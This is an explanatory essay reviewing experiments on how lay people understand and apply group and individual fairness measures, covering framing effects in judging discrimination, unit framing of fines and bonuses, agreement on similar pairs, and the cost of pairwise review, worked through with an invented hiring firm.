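Employers and public agencies may ask people to choose a fairness measure as well as to understand one. *Utility on the brain* (Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald, 2026) tested whether ethical guidance changes that choice. In March 2024, the researchers told 109 people in a Zurich laboratory about an employment agency that uses predictions to decide which job seekers receive coaching. Participants saw tables of correct and incorrect predictions for Black and white job seekers, then chose one of four group measures, with no individual measure on offer.

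Half of the participants picked a measure directly. The others first decided who benefits from coaching, and then whether people who would not find a job afterwards deserve coaching as much as people who would. These two answers determined the measure.

Guidance led more participants to choose equal opportunity: 31 of 55 did so, compared with 17 of 54 without guidance. Only 6 chose to compare the system's accuracy for the two groups, which had been the most popular choice without guidance, with 19. But the procedure also made equal opportunity more likely by chance. Anyone who decided that only people who would find a job should count ended up with that measure, whatever their first answer had been. A person who answered both questions at random would therefore arrive at equal opportunity half the time, compared with a quarter of the time when picking at random from four options. Kandul and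 colleagues acknowledge that the guided answers are consistent with random choice.

Kandul and colleagues did not measure whether guidance left participants better informed, although they write that it enables lay people to make more informed decisions. Participants had to answer practice questions about the tables, and they could not finish until they had correctly calculated the rates for their chosen measure. This ensured minimum competence but left no comprehension score to compare. All participants also had a background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so they are a poor guide to how well the public would understand the measures. Guided and unguided participants did not differ in how fair they thought the agency's decisions were. A larger gap between the two groups on their chosen measure lowered their ratings.

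Even specialists can mix up these rates. Kandul and colleagues state that the agency gave coaching to 78% of the white job seekers who would find a job with its help. They also report that 88% of white job seekers received coaching, 69% received it and found a job, and the system classified 77% correctly. These figures imply that about 95% of those who would find a job with coaching received it. Dividing 69 by 88 gives 78%, but that is the share of coached white job seekers who found a job.

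### A test that included individual measures

The 2026 dashboard study by Verheyden and colleagues tested how well people understood an individual fairness measure. Participants took a tutorial of about nine minutes, answered nine questions, used the dashboard and then answered the same questions again. The median score rose only slightly, from 40% before using the dashboard to 43% after.

Six of the nine questions required a written answer, because people can guess or recognise the right option in a multiple-choice test without being able to produce it. This makes the test harder than the one Saha and colleagues used, so the two tests' percentages are not comparable.

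In one question, participants had to explain the consistency score and the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most favoured group. Markers gave one half-mark for knowing that the consistency score is about individuals and another for knowing that the impact ratio is about groups. Verheyden and colleagues published only a combined score for the whole test, so readers cannot see which measure participants explained better. Publishing the half-marks separately would allow a first, small comparison.

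The combined score cannot show how well people understood the fairness measures themselves. Questions about the measures' definitions made up 16% of the marks, while 72% of the marks involved the dashboard's overall fairness score, a weighted blend of all four measures. A low total might mean that people misunderstood the measures, the blend or both.

Explanations did not help as much as participants thought. Of the 70 participants, 28 named the page that explained the measures, with definitions and examples, as one of the most helpful parts of the dashboard. Those 28 averaged 45.0% on the test, and everyone else averaged 45.3%. People who said they were already comfortable with fairness measures felt they understood the dashboard better (a correlation of 0.51), but their test scores were not reliably higher.

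### More understandable than what?

Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024) write in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* that earlier work found demographic parity "more understandable to laypeople" than competing measures. In Saha and colleagues' survey, those measures were three other parity rules, each of which adds a condition about who is qualified. A rule without such a condition is plausibly easier to follow. But demographic parity was reliably easier to understand than only one of the three, which was awkwardly worded and had four questions left after others were dropped. The survey did not test individual fairness.

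Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, found that demographic parity best matched most participants' choices. This does not show that participants understood the rule, because people can choose in line with a rule they could not explain.

*Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) asked lay people about individual fairness instead of group fairness, to limit the influence of cognitive load and mathematical ability on their judgements. This design assumes that individual fairness is easier for lay people to judge, but the study did not test that assumption by also asking about group fairness.

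## What people compare a group's share with

Women make up 16% of the people the invented firm hired. Nobody can tell from that figure alone whether the firm was fair. Someone has to choose a standard to compare it with, and the conclusion depends on which standard they choose.

| Standard | Women's share under the standard | Women among 19 hires if the firm had met it |
|---|---|---|
| An equal split between the sexes | 50% | 9.5 |
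| All applicants | 20% | 3.8 |
| Qualified applicants | 17% | 3.2 |

The firm hired three women, which is as close as it could get to their share of the qualified applicants, one fewer than their share of all applicants, and six or seven fewer than an equal split. To come near an equal split, the firm would have had to hire nine of the ten women and ten of the 40 men, selection rates of 90% and 25%. At least five of those nine women would have been unqualified.

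Specialists also disagree about the standard. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of research on AI image generators, describes some researchers who want an even split between men and women in the pictures and others who want the split to match real-world figures. One team that wanted a real-world match found that the pictures came within five percentage points of the American workforce for only 8 of 43 occupations.

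### One employer, two verdicts

*A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination* (Hsee and Li, 2022) reports ten experiments on the standard people use when nobody gives them one. Participants read about a decision-maker who accepted half of a pool of equally qualified candidates, in which one group outnumbered the other. Some then saw the make-up of the accepted candidates, and others saw the make-up of those rejected.

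In Study 1A, 448 Americans read about a school principal hiring teachers. Women were 20% of the applicants, 20% of those hired and 20% of those rejected, so the principal hired women and men at the same rate. Participants saw only one of the last two figures, but either implies the other. They rated the principal on a nine-point scale, where 5 was neutral and higher numbers meant bias against women. People who saw the hires gave an average rating of 5.64, and people who saw the rejections gave 4.53. Both averages differed reliably from 5, so participants judged the same principal biased against women in one case and against men in the other. The two averages differed by a little over half a standard deviation (d = 0.57).

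Hsee and Li asked another 154 people what the ideal share of women would be. The median answer was 50% for both hires and rejections. The principal could not have achieved either. With 20 women among 100 applicants for 50 jobs, hiring all the women would make them only 40% of the hires.

Participants in Study 1B considered a company that received 200 applications, 20 of them from underrepresented minorities, and hired 100 people. The median participant said that 50 of the hires would fairly come from minorities, which is equally impossible because only 20 minority candidates applied.

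Poor arithmetic does not explain this, because participants who could work out the make-up of the group they had not seen still did not use it in their verdicts. In Study 1C, a library with 50 female and 10 male librarians had to dismiss half its staff. Participants could earn a bonus for answering comprehension questions, one of which asked them to work out the make-up of the unseen group. Almost 96% got every question right, and the gap between the two versions was nearly as large among them (d = 0.32) as in the full sample (0.34).

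People who compare a group's share with 50% can also miss real bias. In Study 2, a company with 140 Northerners and 60 Southerners laid off half its staff. In one version it kept 50 of each, or 36% of the Northerners and 83% of the Southerners. Participants who learned that half of the remaining staff were Southerners gave an average rating only about half a point from the middle of an 11-point scale.

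The effect also changed what people did. In Study 3, each participant was going to write an essay supporting Biden or Trump, which a research assistant would pass or fail. The assistant had already marked 48 essays, 36 by Biden supporters and 12 by Trump supporters, and had passed half of each group's. Among Biden supporters, 11% of those who saw the passes asked for a different assistant, compared with 51% of those who saw the fails. Trump supporters showed the reverse pattern, with 41% asking after seeing the passes and 16% after seeing the fails.

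### Two habits that produce the effect

Hsee and Li explain their results by two habits. People neglect the side they have not been shown, and they expect the side they can see to be split equally. Let A be the minority's share of the people accepted and R its share of the people rejected. Judged bias against the minority is then

J(accepted shown) = −(A − 50%) + k

J(rejected shown) = (R − 50%) + k

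where k stands for everything else that affects the judgement. The signs differ because a small share of the hires looks bad for the minority, while a small share of the rejections looks good for it. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

J(accepted shown) − J(rejected shown) = 100% − (A + R)

When the decision-maker accepts exactly half the candidates, the average of A and R is C, the minority's share of the pool, so the difference is 100% − 2C. This is positive whenever the minority makes up less than half the pool, whether or not the decision-maker is biased.

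At the invented firm, women are 16% of the hires and 23% of the rejections. A reader who sees only the hires notices that women are 34 percentage points short of an equal split and suspects bias against them. A reader who sees only the rejections finds that 77% are men, 27 points above an equal split, and suspects bias against men. Neither reader makes the comparison relevant to demographic parity, which is between 16% and 23%, a gap of seven points.

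The model predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. The formula implies that the gap between the two verdicts should grow as the minority shrinks, but the gap was 0.8 points on the nine-point scale when the minority was 10% of the pool (Study 1B) and 2.0 points when it was 30% (Study 6). The two scenarios also differed in other ways, since the first was about jobs and the second about a political committee, and Hsee and Li claim to predict only the direction.

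The share people expect need not be 50%. In *Supporting Information for A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, Hsee and Li replace 50% with whatever share people expect, so the difference between the verdicts equals the sum of the two expected shares minus 2C, where C is the minority's share of applicants. Study 7 tested this with a national committee that had 100 applicants, 36 of them from a minority group. When the minority came from Republican-leaning states, people expected roughly half and the usual effect appeared. When it came from Rhode Island, they expected an average of 14% among those accepted and 25% among those rejected. The formula then gives 39% − 72%, or −33%, which predicts a reversal, and the effect did reverse. People who saw that 18 of the 50 members came from Rhode Island thought the organiser favoured Rhode Island, although 18 of the 50 people rejected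 also came from there.

### What brings the two verdicts together

Showing both sides helped in Study 4, which was about a country deciding which refugees to keep. People who saw the make-up of both groups gave ratings between those of people who saw only one. Their average was 4.3 on a seven-point scale, still slightly toward bias against the minority.

Asking people to work out the missing numbers had a larger effect. In Study 5, a college admitted half of its 100 applicants from the east side of a city and half of its 300 from the west side. Prompting people to think about the case left the usual gap in place (5.55 against 4.72, where 5 was neutral), but prompting them to calculate how many people from each side the college had rejected, or admitted, closed it (4.97 against 4.95).

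The calculation prompt was a less complete remedy than those averages suggest, because the spread of individual ratings barely changed. The standard deviation was about 1.3 with the prompt and 1.4 without it. Some participants must therefore still have seen bias in one direction or the other, and the prompt mainly stopped them from leaning the same way. In Study 6, participants agreed much more when the two parties were equally represented among the applicants. The two verdicts were then the same, and the standard deviations were 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 1.7 and 2.0 when 70% of the applicants were Democrats.

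Hsee and Li advise firms to publish the make-up of their applicants or of the people they rejected. Newspaper readers usually know only who works at a firm, so they could not work out who was rejected even if they thought to. Suppose two firms each hire half of their applicants. At the first, women are 30% of the hires and 10% of the rejections. At the second, they are 40% of the hires and 60% of the rejections. The first firm therefore hired 75% of the women who applied and 44% of the men, while the second hired 40% of the women and 60% of the men. Yet the first looks worse to a reader who sees only the hires, because women are a smaller share of them.

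People who neglect the pool can also blame the smaller group for its small share. *Base Rate Neglect as a Source of Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Hagmann, Sajons and Tinsley, 2025) reports four experiments with 9,002 people. In one, participants learned the true share of women among the top performers in a mostly male pool of candidates. Men and women performed equally well, so most top performers were men only because most candidates were. Participants who were told the share became less likely to hire women. Another experiment indicated that this came from a statistical mistake, not a wish to discriminate.

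### When people learn that the groups differ

The applicants in Hsee and Li's experiments were equally qualified, which removed one obvious reason for unequal results. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, studied what happens when people do have grounds to expect a difference. Their participants judged a system for detecting cancer in patients from "Race A" and "Race B". In one example, a model trained only on Race A was right 88% of the time and a model trained only on Race B 78% of the time. Participants rated the fairness of three possible final systems:

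- one that was right 88% of the time for both races
- one that was right 83% of the time for both
- one that kept the difference, at 88% and 78%

Participants rated equal accuracy as fairer when the two separate models were equally accurate, or when they had no figures for those models. When the separate models differed by ten points, the system that kept the difference got the highest average rating. It was rated reliably higher than the compromise at the average, but its lead over the system that matched the better group was not statistically significant in some comparisons.

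This preference is strange if fairness is about what happens to patients. Raising accuracy for Race B from 78% to 88% helps Race B and leaves Race A at 88%. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the separate models' accuracy as a reference point and judged each system by how far it departed from that. Some may also have doubted that 88% was achievable for Race B, although the question presented it as an available option.

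Participants seem to have considered why the groups differed. When the race with the more accurate model also had three or 20 times as much training data, a shortage of data could explain the other race's lower accuracy, and participants did not reliably rate any system above the others. When the race with more data had the less accurate model, a shortage of data could not explain the difference, and participants rated the system that kept the difference higher in most comparisons.

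The study measured preference, and its participants were hardly lay people. Tong and colleagues recruited them between November 2023 and January 2024 through a university's electrical engineering and computer science mailing lists, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups about data science. Of the 380 people who started the survey, 85 finished it and passed the checks for consistency and attention. More than half of them rated their knowledge of machine learning above the middle of the scale. The survey also concerned the accuracy of a medical service, which a hospital can improve for one group without taking anything from another, whereas a firm with 19 vacancies can hire another woman only by turning down a man.

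### Equal in which unit?

Even people who agree that two parties should get equal treatment have to decide what to equalise. In *Arbitrary Fairness in Reward and Punishments*, Evers, O'Donnell and Inbar (2022) told participants about two companies that the government had fined for underpaying their taxes. Some participants read that Company A was fined €75,000 and Company B €55,000, while others read that A was fined 50 days' profit and B 55 days' profit. The fines were the same in both versions, because A made €1,500 a day and B made €1,000. People who saw the fines in euros thought they were unfair to A, and people who saw them in days thought they were unfair to B.

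Giving people the converted figures reduced the inconsistency but did not remove it. In another experiment, a supervisor gave bonuses to two workers whose points were worth different amounts of money. Ratings of the same bonuses differed by 21 on a 101-point scale depending on whether participants saw them in points or dollars. When participants saw both units, the ratings still differed by 8 depending on which unit came first.

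People made the same mistake at their own expense. Evers and colleagues had 200 pairs of people play a throwing game in which one player earned 25 cents a point and the other 50 cents. The lower-paid player then divided a bonus between them, in either dollars or points. Those dividing dollars kept 57% of its value, and those dividing points kept 37%. After an assistant converted the amounts and let them change their minds, they kept 56% and 42%. One player who had split the points evenly realised that this left him with too little money, but said "it just feels so wrong to not split the bonus evenly".

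Exley and Kessler (2020), in *Equity Concerns are Narrowly Framed*, found a similar habit in experiments with more than 3,300 people. In the simplest experiment, participants adjusted the earnings of two other people, who held small tokens worth one cent and large tokens worth two. In 28% to 48% of decisions, depending on what the two people held at the start, participants equalised only the kind of token they were allocating and left total earnings unequal. The version published in 2024 reports the same pattern in more realistic settings, including tax.

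Group parity can also be measured in different units. If the invented firm hired five men and five women, it would hire equal numbers of each, but the selection rates would be 12.5% for men and 50% for women. However, the unit experiments present two companies or two workers side by side, so they are closer to the question of individual fairness. They are evidence against any simple claim that people judge two cases reliably once they can see both.

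### Which of these are mistakes

The accept-reject effect is a mistake whatever one believes about fairness. A person may believe that half of a school's new teachers should be women. If they learn that 80% of the rejected applicants were men, they should work out that 80% of the new teachers are men too, and object as strongly as someone who saw the hiring figures. Participants in Study 1A instead concluded that the principal had discriminated against men.

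An equal split can be a reasonable aim for a staff room, or for the bipartisan committee in Study 6, where balance between the parties is arguably the purpose. Hsee and Li themselves accept that a mostly male technology firm may do well to favour women. But participants had to judge whether a particular employer had discriminated, and it is a mistake to treat an unequal split as proof of that.

*Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021), a guide to choosing a fairness measure, bases the choice of standard on why groups differ. If fewer women are qualified because of past discrimination, an employer may choose to treat the groups as equally qualified to help correct it. Assuming equal rates would make no sense in a test for breast cancer, since 99% of cases occur in women. Someone who disregards a real difference between groups may therefore be making a moral choice or a factual error,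 and it is impossible to tell which from the hiring figures alone.

*A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness Metrics in Machine Learning* (2024) retells an example from the philosophical literature in which the standards can lead to very different judgments. Professional thieves reoffend 90% of the time and amateurs 10% of the time. One group contains 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, and the other contains 10 professionals and 100 amateurs. A system predicts that every professional will reoffend and no amateur will. It treats all professionals alike and all amateurs alike, regardless of group. Yet among people who would not reoffend, it flags 53% of the first group and 1% of the second. Working correctly from the same figures, an onlooker who compares similar individuals will find nothing wrong, while one who compares the groups' error rates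 will find a large disparity.

Judging the same fines differently when the unit changes is a mistake, in that the fines cannot be unfair to both companies. Evers and colleagues don't say which judgment is wrong, because that depends on the purpose of the penalty. If two drivers each knock down a traffic light, equal fines make sense for repairing the damage, and fines in proportion to income make sense for deterring both drivers equally. Participants cannot easily defend letting the printed unit determine their judgment. When people were asked to set a company's fine themselves, 61% said afterwards that fines should take profits into account, but the unit influenced the fines those people set too.

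Someone comparing a like-for-like pair still has to decide what both people deserved, even though using each person as the standard for the other seems to avoid the problem. In *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026) taught participants an explicit rule for which employees had earned a pay rise, then asked them to flag individual decisions that might be biased. Participants were more likely to suspect bias when supervisors had refused a rise than when they had granted one, and the researchers attributed this to how participants judged what the fair decision would have been.

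## How people judge whether two similar people were treated alike

In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation* (2019), Jung, Kearns and colleagues showed 43 university students pairs of criminal records from a Florida county. They asked whether a program that predicts reoffending should treat the two defendants equally. In one sample pair, both defendants are men facing felony charges. One is white and 25, with six earlier adult offences and a juvenile misdemeanour. The other is Black and 29, with ten earlier adult offences and a different kind of juvenile offence.

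Someone checking whether a system treated such a pair alike has to do five things:

1. Read both profiles.
2. Find the differences. These two men differ in age, race, juvenile record and number of earlier offences.
3. Decide which differences matter, and whether they are small enough for the two people to count as similar.
4. Compare the outcomes.
5. Decide whether any gap between the outcomes is larger than the differences between the people can justify.

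An experimenter who calls two applicants equally qualified lets participants go straight to step 4.

People can notice unequal treatment without knowing which treatment was right. Jung and colleagues retell a remark attributed to the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser after campus protests in the 1960s. He said the police had treated him unjustly, because they hit him without provocation, but not unfairly, because they did the same to everyone else. Working out which of two unequal decisions was the mistake is harder and requires a view of what each person deserved.

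### Why one pair may be light work

Relational complexity is psychologists' term for the number of things a person must relate to one another in a single step of reasoning. Working memory, which holds a small amount of information while a person uses it, limits that number.

Comparing 16 of 40 with 3 of 10 involves four numbers, and changing any one of them can change the answer. Checking a pair of applicants also involves four facts (two sets of qualifications and two outcomes), but a person can compare them two at a time. After comparing the qualifications, they can forget the details, remember only "alike", and turn to the outcomes. People can also compare rates in steps by working out 40% first, but they have to divide and then remember the result while they work out 30%.

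A person comparing two applicants also needs to know only which one is more qualified, or whether they are equally qualified. The person does not need to know by what ratio their qualifications differ, or to choose a denominator.

This advantage shrinks as profiles include more attributes. A judge can rank two applicants directly when one matches or beats the other on every point. But if one has more experience and the other has a better degree, the judge has to decide how many years of experience the better degree is worth. That judgement involves four values and a conversion rate, so it is no simpler than comparing two fractions.

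This describes the tasks but does not measure how people perform them, and the supporting evidence is indirect. *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data* (Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier psychological work suggesting that people find relative judgements easier than absolute ones. Comparing two people would then be easier than rating one person alone, but comparing two groups' selection rates is also a relative judgement. Jung and colleagues believe that yes-or-no answers about pairs are easier to collect than numerical distances, but they did not test this.

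### Dividing a loan between two applicants

In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2020) used the simplest kind of applicant profile, a single number. They told participants about a loan officer with $50,000 to divide between two applicants with different loan repayment rates. Participants rated the fairness of three divisions: giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate, splitting the money equally, and splitting it in proportion to the two rates. In the first study, in March 2018, 200 Americans each saw one of four pairs of applicants.

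| Repayment rates | Proportional split | Reliable differences in rated fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | $26,190 and $23,810 | Equal and proportional splits above all-to-one |
| 70% and 40% | $31,818 and $18,182 | Proportional split above both others |
| 90% and 10% | $45,000 and $5,000 | Proportional split and all-to-one above equal split |
| 100% and 20% | $41,667 and $8,333 | Proportional split above equal split |

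Participants' preferences depended on how similar the applicants were. They preferred an equal split to giving one applicant everything when the repayment rates were five percentage points apart, but not when they were 30 points apart or more.

Saxena and colleagues used the ratings to compare three definitions of fairness to individuals. The first is the individual fairness of Dwork and colleagues. The second, meritocratic fairness, forbids favouring a worse applicant over a better one. The third, calibrated fairness, requires treatment in proportion to merit. Of the three divisions, only the proportional split satisfies calibrated fairness, so the researchers conclude that people tend to prefer this definition.

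The result is still consistent with individual fairness. Suppose we measure the distance between two applicants by the gap between their repayment rates, and treat each applicant's share of the money as their chance of getting a loan. For the 70% and 40% pair, the proportional shares are 27 percentage points apart, within the 30 points that the formula allows. The proportional split also satisfies the formula for the other three pairs. Participants objected to giving equal amounts to people who were clearly unequal, which individual fairness does not require.

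In April 2018, Saxena and colleagues repeated the study with 1,800 people and stated the race of the two applicants, both men. When the white applicant had the better repayment rate, participants rated the proportional split as fairer than all-to-one for every pair of rates. When the Black applicant had the better rate, they did so only for the two pairs with the closest rates. For the two pairs with the most unequal rates, they rated all-to-one as fairer than an equal split only if the Black applicant got the money. A third study, with another 1,800 people in early 2019, found a similar pattern in favour of women.

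Saxena and colleagues see this as support for affirmative action. Whatever the motive, participants judged the same repayment rates differently when they knew a fact that all three definitions treat as irrelevant. Each participant saw only one version, so the average shift does not show that any one person was inconsistent. The studies measured preference, and the task was easier than most real ones because participants had only one relevant number to consider and the officer could split the loan, whereas a firm cannot split a job between two applicants.

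### How often people agree

Real profiles contain several facts, and people have to decide for themselves who is similar. The most recent measurements of agreement come from Shah (2026), in *Elicited Adaptation*, who used the same Florida data as Jung and colleagues. For each of two populations, Black defendants and white defendants, ten people judged which of 500 pairs were similar. The profiles left out race. Shah reports agreement as Fleiss' kappa:

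κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Kappa measures how much more often two people give the same answer about the same pair than they would by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Shah found 0.55 for the Black defendants and 0.51 for the white defendants. At those values, if people called half of the pairs similar, any two of them would have agreed on about three pairs in four.

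Shah then recruited 30 Black and 30 white respondents and asked a different question, whether a particular gap between two defendants' risk scores was acceptable given that the defendants were similar. Each respondent judged 200 pairs. Agreement was lower, with a kappa of 0.40 among the Black respondents and 0.43 among the white respondents. Black respondents accepted 42% of the gaps and white respondents accepted 50%, so two people from the same group gave the same answer about 71% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

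Respondents' limits varied widely. On a risk scale from 0 to 1, the middle half of Black respondents set limits between 0.02 and 0.10, and the middle half of white respondents between 0.035 and 0.178. The difference between the two panels could be due to chance. People therefore disagree about how similar two people are and about how differently a system may treat them, which are the two sides of the individual fairness formula.

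Shah paired defendants only with others of the same race, so even this moderate agreement comes from the less contentious comparisons. Shah points out that a system could pass every such comparison while giving everyone in one racial group a score of 0 and everyone in the other a score of 1. Detecting racial discrimination therefore requires comparing people of different races.

*Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (2019) deliberately avoids asking people to compare defendants across racial groups, which it calls "virtually impossible" for a human judge to do fairly. Its method counts two people as similar if they have the same rank for risk within their own group. But a system that gave the same outcome to people of the same rank would select the same share of each group. That is demographic parity, so the question about individuals would become one about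 groups.

Jung and colleagues did show race and drew pairs at random from the whole data set. Each student judged 50 pairs, and the researchers trained a separate prediction model to follow each student's answers. Following some students' answers added only a few prediction errors. For other students, every step toward following their answers made the model less accurate. Even among students who had called for equal treatment about 16 times, the models' error rates varied by nearly eight percentage points.

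The students evidently differed in how many pairs they wanted the model to treat equally, and in which ones. Some of the variation may have come from the random draw of pairs, though, and Jung and colleagues do not report how often two students agreed about the same pair.

### Whether one person is consistent

The direct way to test whether someone judges consistently is to show them the same pair twice, some time apart. Neither Jung and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report doing this, so there is less evidence about consistency within a person than about agreement between people.

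The study by Wang and colleagues comes closest to testing how people judge whether two similar people were treated alike. Twenty Americans who said they had served on a jury each reviewed the same 200 defendants, one at a time. They rated on a five-point scale how likely each defendant was to reoffend within two years, and said whether they would grant bail.

| Rated chance of reoffending | Average share granted bail | Strictest participant | Most lenient participant |
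|---|---|---|---|
| Neither likely nor unlikely | 85% | 50% | 100% |
| Likely | 43% | 0% | 96% |
| Extremely likely | 19% | 0% | 77% |

Two participants who saw the same risk in a defendant could therefore treat that defendant in opposite ways. The table also suggests that a single participant could be inconsistent. The participant who granted bail to 77% of the defendants they rated "extremely likely" to reoffend refused it to the other 23%. That may have been reasonable, since defendants with the same rating on a five-point scale could still differ in risk, and the charge could matter too.

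Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. When participants felt confident, their bail decisions matched what defendants later did 65% of the time, compared with 62% when they did not. One participant was right 83% of the time when confident and 59% otherwise, while another did slightly worse when confident (58% against 62%). These figures concern predictions about single defendants, but they are a reason not to assume that a judgement is reliable because it feels easy.

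A person can also give sensible answers to every question that together imply something they would reject. Suppose someone compares five defendants, ordered by criminal record, and says that each is similar enough to the next that their risk scores should differ by at most 0.05. Together, these four judgements imply that the first and last scores should differ by at most 0.20, even if that person would never call those two defendants similar. Shah treats pairwise judgements mathematically as chains of this kind. Jung and colleagues allow for the problem by not requiring anyone's answers to be consistent.

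### What people do when they can choose how to check

In all of these studies, the researchers decided what participants should judge. In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2021) instead let people explore a lending system in their own way. They began with workshops for 12 people in the United States, Britain and Japan, who discussed invented loan applications. In the English version, Mark Benson, a homeowner with a very good credit score, got a small loan for a used car, but Jennifer Clary, whose details were very similar, did not.

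Workshop participants asked for a way to find similar applications with different outcomes, which is the comparison that individual fairness calls for. Nakao and colleagues added this feature to their software. They then gave 388 people, most of them in Europe, 20 minutes to examine 300 decisions by a model trained on real loan data with the software. Only 67 compared individual applications, although 250 used some part of the comparison panel.

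When asked how they had judged fairness, 26% of users mentioned whether applicants could afford the loan, 16% equality of opportunity and 15% individual fairness. People can judge affordability from a single application. They may like the idea of comparing two similar applicants but not do it unless someone shows them the pair. The layout probably also discouraged comparison, because users had to select one application and then pick another from a scatter plot.

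Participants rated mental demand and effort relatively high on a standard workload questionnaire. Those ratings cover the whole session, in which people sorted lists, read charts and adjusted the model, so they do not show how demanding a single comparison is.

Participants' judgments of individual cases were only weakly related to their ratings of the system as a whole. On average, they marked 28 applications as fairly decided and 7 as unfairly decided. People who marked a larger share as unfair tended to rate the system as less fair overall, but the correlation was −0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in ratings.

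The model did have a flaw, in that it selected foreign applicants at 72% of the rate for citizens. Participants called the decision unfair in 24% of their verdicts on foreigners and 16% of those on citizens, and Nakao and colleagues conclude that participants seemed able to identify the problem. But many participants said they had found no systematic errors, and about two-thirds of the "unfair" marks went to applications that the model had accepted, so participants were often objecting to loans they thought the bank should have refused.

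Participants could also suggest how much weight the model should give to each fact about an applicant, and 230 did so. Their pooled suggestions raised the ratio of selection rates from 0.72 to 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold. Applied separately, the suggestions of 115 people raised the ratio and those of the other 115 lowered it. By this measure, a panel's combined judgement can therefore be useful even when one person's is as likely to harm as to help. However, the ratio is a measure of group parity, which participants were not asked to improve.

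### Facts that count and facts that are missing

Jung and colleagues give an everyday example of comparing two people. After an umpire penalised Serena Williams for arguing with him in the 2018 US Open final, the former player James Blake objected that he had said worse without being penalised. Blake knew what he had said, how umpires had reacted and what players normally expect, while someone comparing two profiles knows only what is on them.

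Nakao and colleagues wrote Jennifer Clary's application so that her rejection would look clearly unfair "without any further information". A bank might have more information, and workshop participants feared that the system was using facts it did not show. They also struggled with the facts it did show, and one said they did not really know what a credit score of 921 was. Someone who sees that two scores are close will find it easy to say that the applicants look alike, even without knowing what the scores measure, but whether that answer is right depends on what the scores leave out.

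People may also agree on the facts and disagree about what they mean. In Jung and colleagues' sample pair, the Black defendant had ten earlier offences and the white defendant had six. A student who takes the records at face value will see a difference of four offences. A student who believes that the police watch Black neighbourhoods more closely may discount some of the ten and call the two men similar. Jung and colleagues gave no guidance on this because they wanted students to apply their own ideas of fairness. Reading the profiles more carefully would not make these two students agree, which is partly why critics say that similarity is hard to define.

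### How a group label changes the evidence

Knowing someone's group can also distort how people see evidence about that person. *Seeing What Is Representative* (Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel, 2023) demonstrated this with a deliberately abstract task, given to 241 Americans in June 2021. Participants estimated a number belonging to a fictitious person from either a green group, whose numbers averaged 40, or an orange group, whose numbers averaged 60. They first learned the person's group, then saw a grid with as many black dots as the person's number. The grid appeared for a quarter of a second, too briefly for them to count the dots. They did this 75 times, with feedback each time and a bonus for accuracy.

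Participants saw too few dots when the label was green and too many when it was orange. Esponda and colleagues call this representative signal distortion, because people read the evidence as more typical of the person's group, compared with the other group, than it really is. They estimated its size with the equation

estimate = B + ωμ + (1 − ω)t

where t is the person's true number, μ is the group's average, ω is the weight participants gave to that average, and B is the bias. In the second half of the session, B was −1.7 for the green group and +1.8 for the orange group.

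If a green person and an orange person both had a true number of 50, participants using the estimated weights would on average have guessed 46.3 for the green person and 53.4 for the orange person. About half of that seven-point gap comes from the distortion, and the other half comes from using the group averages. Using the averages was sensible in this experiment because the dots were hard to read and participants earned more for accurate guesses. That justification doesn't apply to someone judging individual fairness, since two people with the same number are alike whatever their colour.

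The distortion disappeared when participants saw members of only one group and did not know another existed. With practice, it also mostly disappeared when they saw the dots before the label. This suggests the label changed how they read the dots rather than how they remembered them. Participants also trusted their own glimpse too much, giving the group average a weight of 16% to 20% when the unreliability of what they saw justified about 44%.

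A like-for-like pair places members of two groups side by side, the kind of contrast that produced the distortion. However, Esponda and colleagues' participants judged one person at a time, and seeing two people together may reduce the distortion. The researchers cite a 2016 study in which evaluators relied more on group stereotypes when they assessed job candidates separately than when they assessed them jointly. Dots and coloured labels also differ greatly from CVs and real groups, about which people already hold beliefs.

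If the effect does carry over, reviewers should decide whether two people are similar before learning either person's group. This would keep group membership from influencing how reviewers interpret the evidence, but it would also prevent them from discounting a criminal record that partly reflects heavier policing of that person's group.

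## How the work grows with the number of people, and what case-by-case review misses

Someone can compare two applicants without counting anybody, but a firm's records contain a great many pairs. Each of n people forms a pair with n − 1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting every pair twice, so the number of pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2

The invented firm's 50 applicants make 1,225 pairs. Only 400 of these (40 × 10) contain a man and a woman. Both people are qualified in 80 of those (20 × 4) and neither is in 120 (20 × 6), so 200 pairs are like-for-like.

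| | 50 applicants | 500 applicants, same proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Rows to sort and count for the selection rates | 50 | 500 |
| All pairs | 1,225 | 124,750 |
| Pairs of a man and a woman | 400 | 40,000 |
| Like-for-like pairs | 200 | 20,000 |

With ten times as many applicants, sorting and counting takes about ten times as long, but there are about a hundred times as many pairs to compare. At one minute a pair, comparing every pair among 50 applicants (1,225 pairs) would take about 20 hours. Comparing every pair among 500 applicants (124,750 pairs) would take 2,079 hours, or about a year of 40-hour weeks.

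Once someone has defined who counts as similar, software can instantly find the similar pairs with different outcomes. Defining similarity is easy in this example because applicants are either qualified or not. With full CVs, someone has to judge how similar each pair is or supply a formula for calculating it. In practice, people who review pairs by eye will see only a sample.

### What a sample of twenty pairs shows

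The firm treated the two people differently in 36 of the 200 like-for-like pairs.

| | Pairs | Only the man hired | Only the woman hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both qualified | 80 | 15 (15 × 1) | 15 (5 × 3) |
| Both unqualified | 120 | 6 (1 × 6) | 0 (19 × 0) |
| Total | 200 | 21 | 15 |

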